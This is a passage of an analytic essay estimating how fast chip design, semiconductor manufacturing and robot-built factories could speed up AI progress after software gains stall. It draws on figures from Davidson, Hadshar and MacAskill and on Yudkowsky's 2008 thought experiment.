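AI developers can test a software idea as soon as they have written the code. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a companion note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), puts the main delay in the software loop at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. Hardware takes longer at almost every step. The table combines their rough figures with the company plans and roadmaps described earlier.

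| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Starting to make a new chip design in an existing factory | Weeks |
| Making as many AI chips as already exist | About 12 months |
| Moving from one main manufacturing node to the next | About 3 years |
| Turning stacked transistor pairs from small test circuits into products | About 8 years (2025 to 2033) |
| Building a new chip factory | Years |
| Completing the first phase of ASML's expansion in Eindhoven | Until 2029 |

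The period in the first row begins only when the design is finished. Before that, engineers have to verify the design by using simulation and mathematical proof to check that the circuits do what they should. If they miss a mistake, they may have to make a new set of masks and manufacture the chip again. AI systems could speed up verification a great deal because it takes place entirely on computers. Doing so would also use some of the compute that AI research needs, which strengthens the reader's objection to Yudkowsky in 2008.

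Developing a new manufacturing process depends much more on physical experiments. Engineers change a material or a step, make trial wafers, measure how many transistors work and try again. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps in a fixed order, and thinking faster does not shorten the time a layer of material takes to form.

Suppose a new chipmaking process takes 24 rounds of trials to develop. In each round, making a trial wafer takes three months, and engineers then spend one month studying the results and planning the next trial. Development takes eight years. If AI systems do the engineers' work 30 times as fast, that month shrinks to a day, but development still takes about six years. If the AI systems also use simulations to halve the number of trials, it takes about three years. If factories also cut the time for each wafer from three months to one, it takes about a year.

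Better simulation is probably the most promising of these improvements, because it needs only computers and AI systems can start work on it immediately. But simulations are only as good as the measurements they rely on, and new materials are the least well measured. Factories can also shorten the wait for a wafer. Wafers spend much of that time in queues between machines, and manufacturers already let urgent ones jump ahead. A company could learn faster by reserving a whole line of machines for experiments, but it would give up the chips those machines could have made, when chips are already scarce.

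Robots could help most with building lithography machines and factories, where the work is largely physical. They could work around the clock and install equipment with fewer mistakes. But someone would have to build the robots first, and precision parts and construction permits would still take time.

In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, Moore's law stalls in 2020, and human engineers need ten years to find a way to keep improving chips. If the engineers were instead software running 64 times as fast as humans by then, the same stall would last less than two months. This estimate assumes that robots improve at the same rate as chips, so that the engineers' hands and instruments keep pace with their thoughts. Yudkowsky noted that if instruments are the limiting resource, their speed determines the speed of the self-improvement loop. Instruments seem more likely to be the limit in chip factories,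 at least at first.

### Better chips after software stalls

If the software loop stalls, AI can probably make up for it first in chip design. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first and chip research later. Much chipmaking knowledge passes from experienced engineers to their apprentices inside companies such as TSMC and ASML, so AI developers have little of it to train on. Those companies are also spread over several countries, and would have to agree to share their data or run the AI systems themselves.

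Chip designs can improve faster than manufacturing because existing factories can make the new chips. Dally expected better designs to yield another factor of ten, which would take five to six years at the recent rate. AI systems that design chips might achieve all of it in two years. Further progress would then depend on design improvements he had not foreseen or on slower work in manufacturing.

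Even a finished design takes time to have much effect. Suppose the world has 100 AI chips and makes another 100 in the next year. If the new chips are twice as fast, total compute after a year equals that of 300 current chips, rather than 200. Doubling chip speed thus raises total compute by only 50% after a year, and by 20% after three months. The effect is smaller if factories add fewer chips, as they may after 2029. A single company can increase its research compute faster by buying a larger share of the new chips.

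The two loops also strengthen each other because, according to Davidson and colleagues, their returns add up. Suppose software has an r of 0.8, so that each doubling of effective compute takes 19% longer than the last when hardware is fixed. If chip technology adds only 0.5, the total is 1.3, and each doubling takes about 15% less time than the last. A chip-technology loop that could never accelerate by itself can therefore make progress accelerate when the software loop is slightly too weak to do so alone.

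This is the main reason Davidson and colleagues give the two loops together a 75% chance of accelerating. But the addition assumes that both loops respond equally fast, while about twelve rounds of software research fit into the three years between manufacturing nodes. Software progress could therefore slow down before better chips arrive to revive it.

Better chips would also remove some causes of a stall, because they would allow more experiments and make compute-intensive algorithms useful. Some ideas that researchers had rejected might then work.

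Physical limits determine how long this can last. Physics still allows a roughly millionfold gain, which Davidson and colleagues equate with two advances as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if capabilities keep growing with effective compute as they have recently. But ordinary silicon chips can probably become only about 200 times as efficient as an H100, which is fewer than eight doublings. To go further, AI systems would have to build a working industry around one of the new devices, which would involve several of the longest delays in the table.

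### Robots that build factories

The chip-production loop does not require better chips. Twice as many robots could build twice as many factories, chips and further robots, so r would be 1 without any other progress. If more robots also lead to better robots, r rises above 1 and growth accelerates. Scarce raw materials could lower r, but Davidson and colleagues note that new methods have more than made up for scarcity in the past. They give this loop an 80% chance of accelerating by itself, the highest of the three, and 90% when combined with the others.

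This loop is also the slowest to start, because it requires general-purpose robots and its first round takes as long as building a factory. It would add almost nothing in the first years after software progress stalled. Its later effect depends on how fast the whole system of robots, factories and power plants can double. If the system doubled every two years, the number of chips would grow 32-fold in ten years, compared with sixfold at the 20% a year that 80,000 Hours considers possible after 2029. If doubling took four years, the number would grow less than sixfold, which is no better than an ordinary chip industry could do.

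World population shows how such a loop can accelerate and how it can stop. Davidson and colleagues use it as their example of growth with an r above 1. More people grew more food and invented better ways to grow it, so the population's doubling time fell from 1,100 years in the first millennium to 40 years between 1960 and 2000. Thorstad uses the same history as a warning. A model from 1960 extended the accelerating curve and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed long before that. The United Nations projection he cites levels off at about 11 billion by 2100.

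The slowdown came mainly because people chose to have fewer children, even though they could have fed more. Governments and companies could likewise decide against covering the land with robot factories, or take years to approve them. Davidson and colleagues leave regulation, conflict and all other human obstacles out of their odds, and say the real chance of acceleration is lower.
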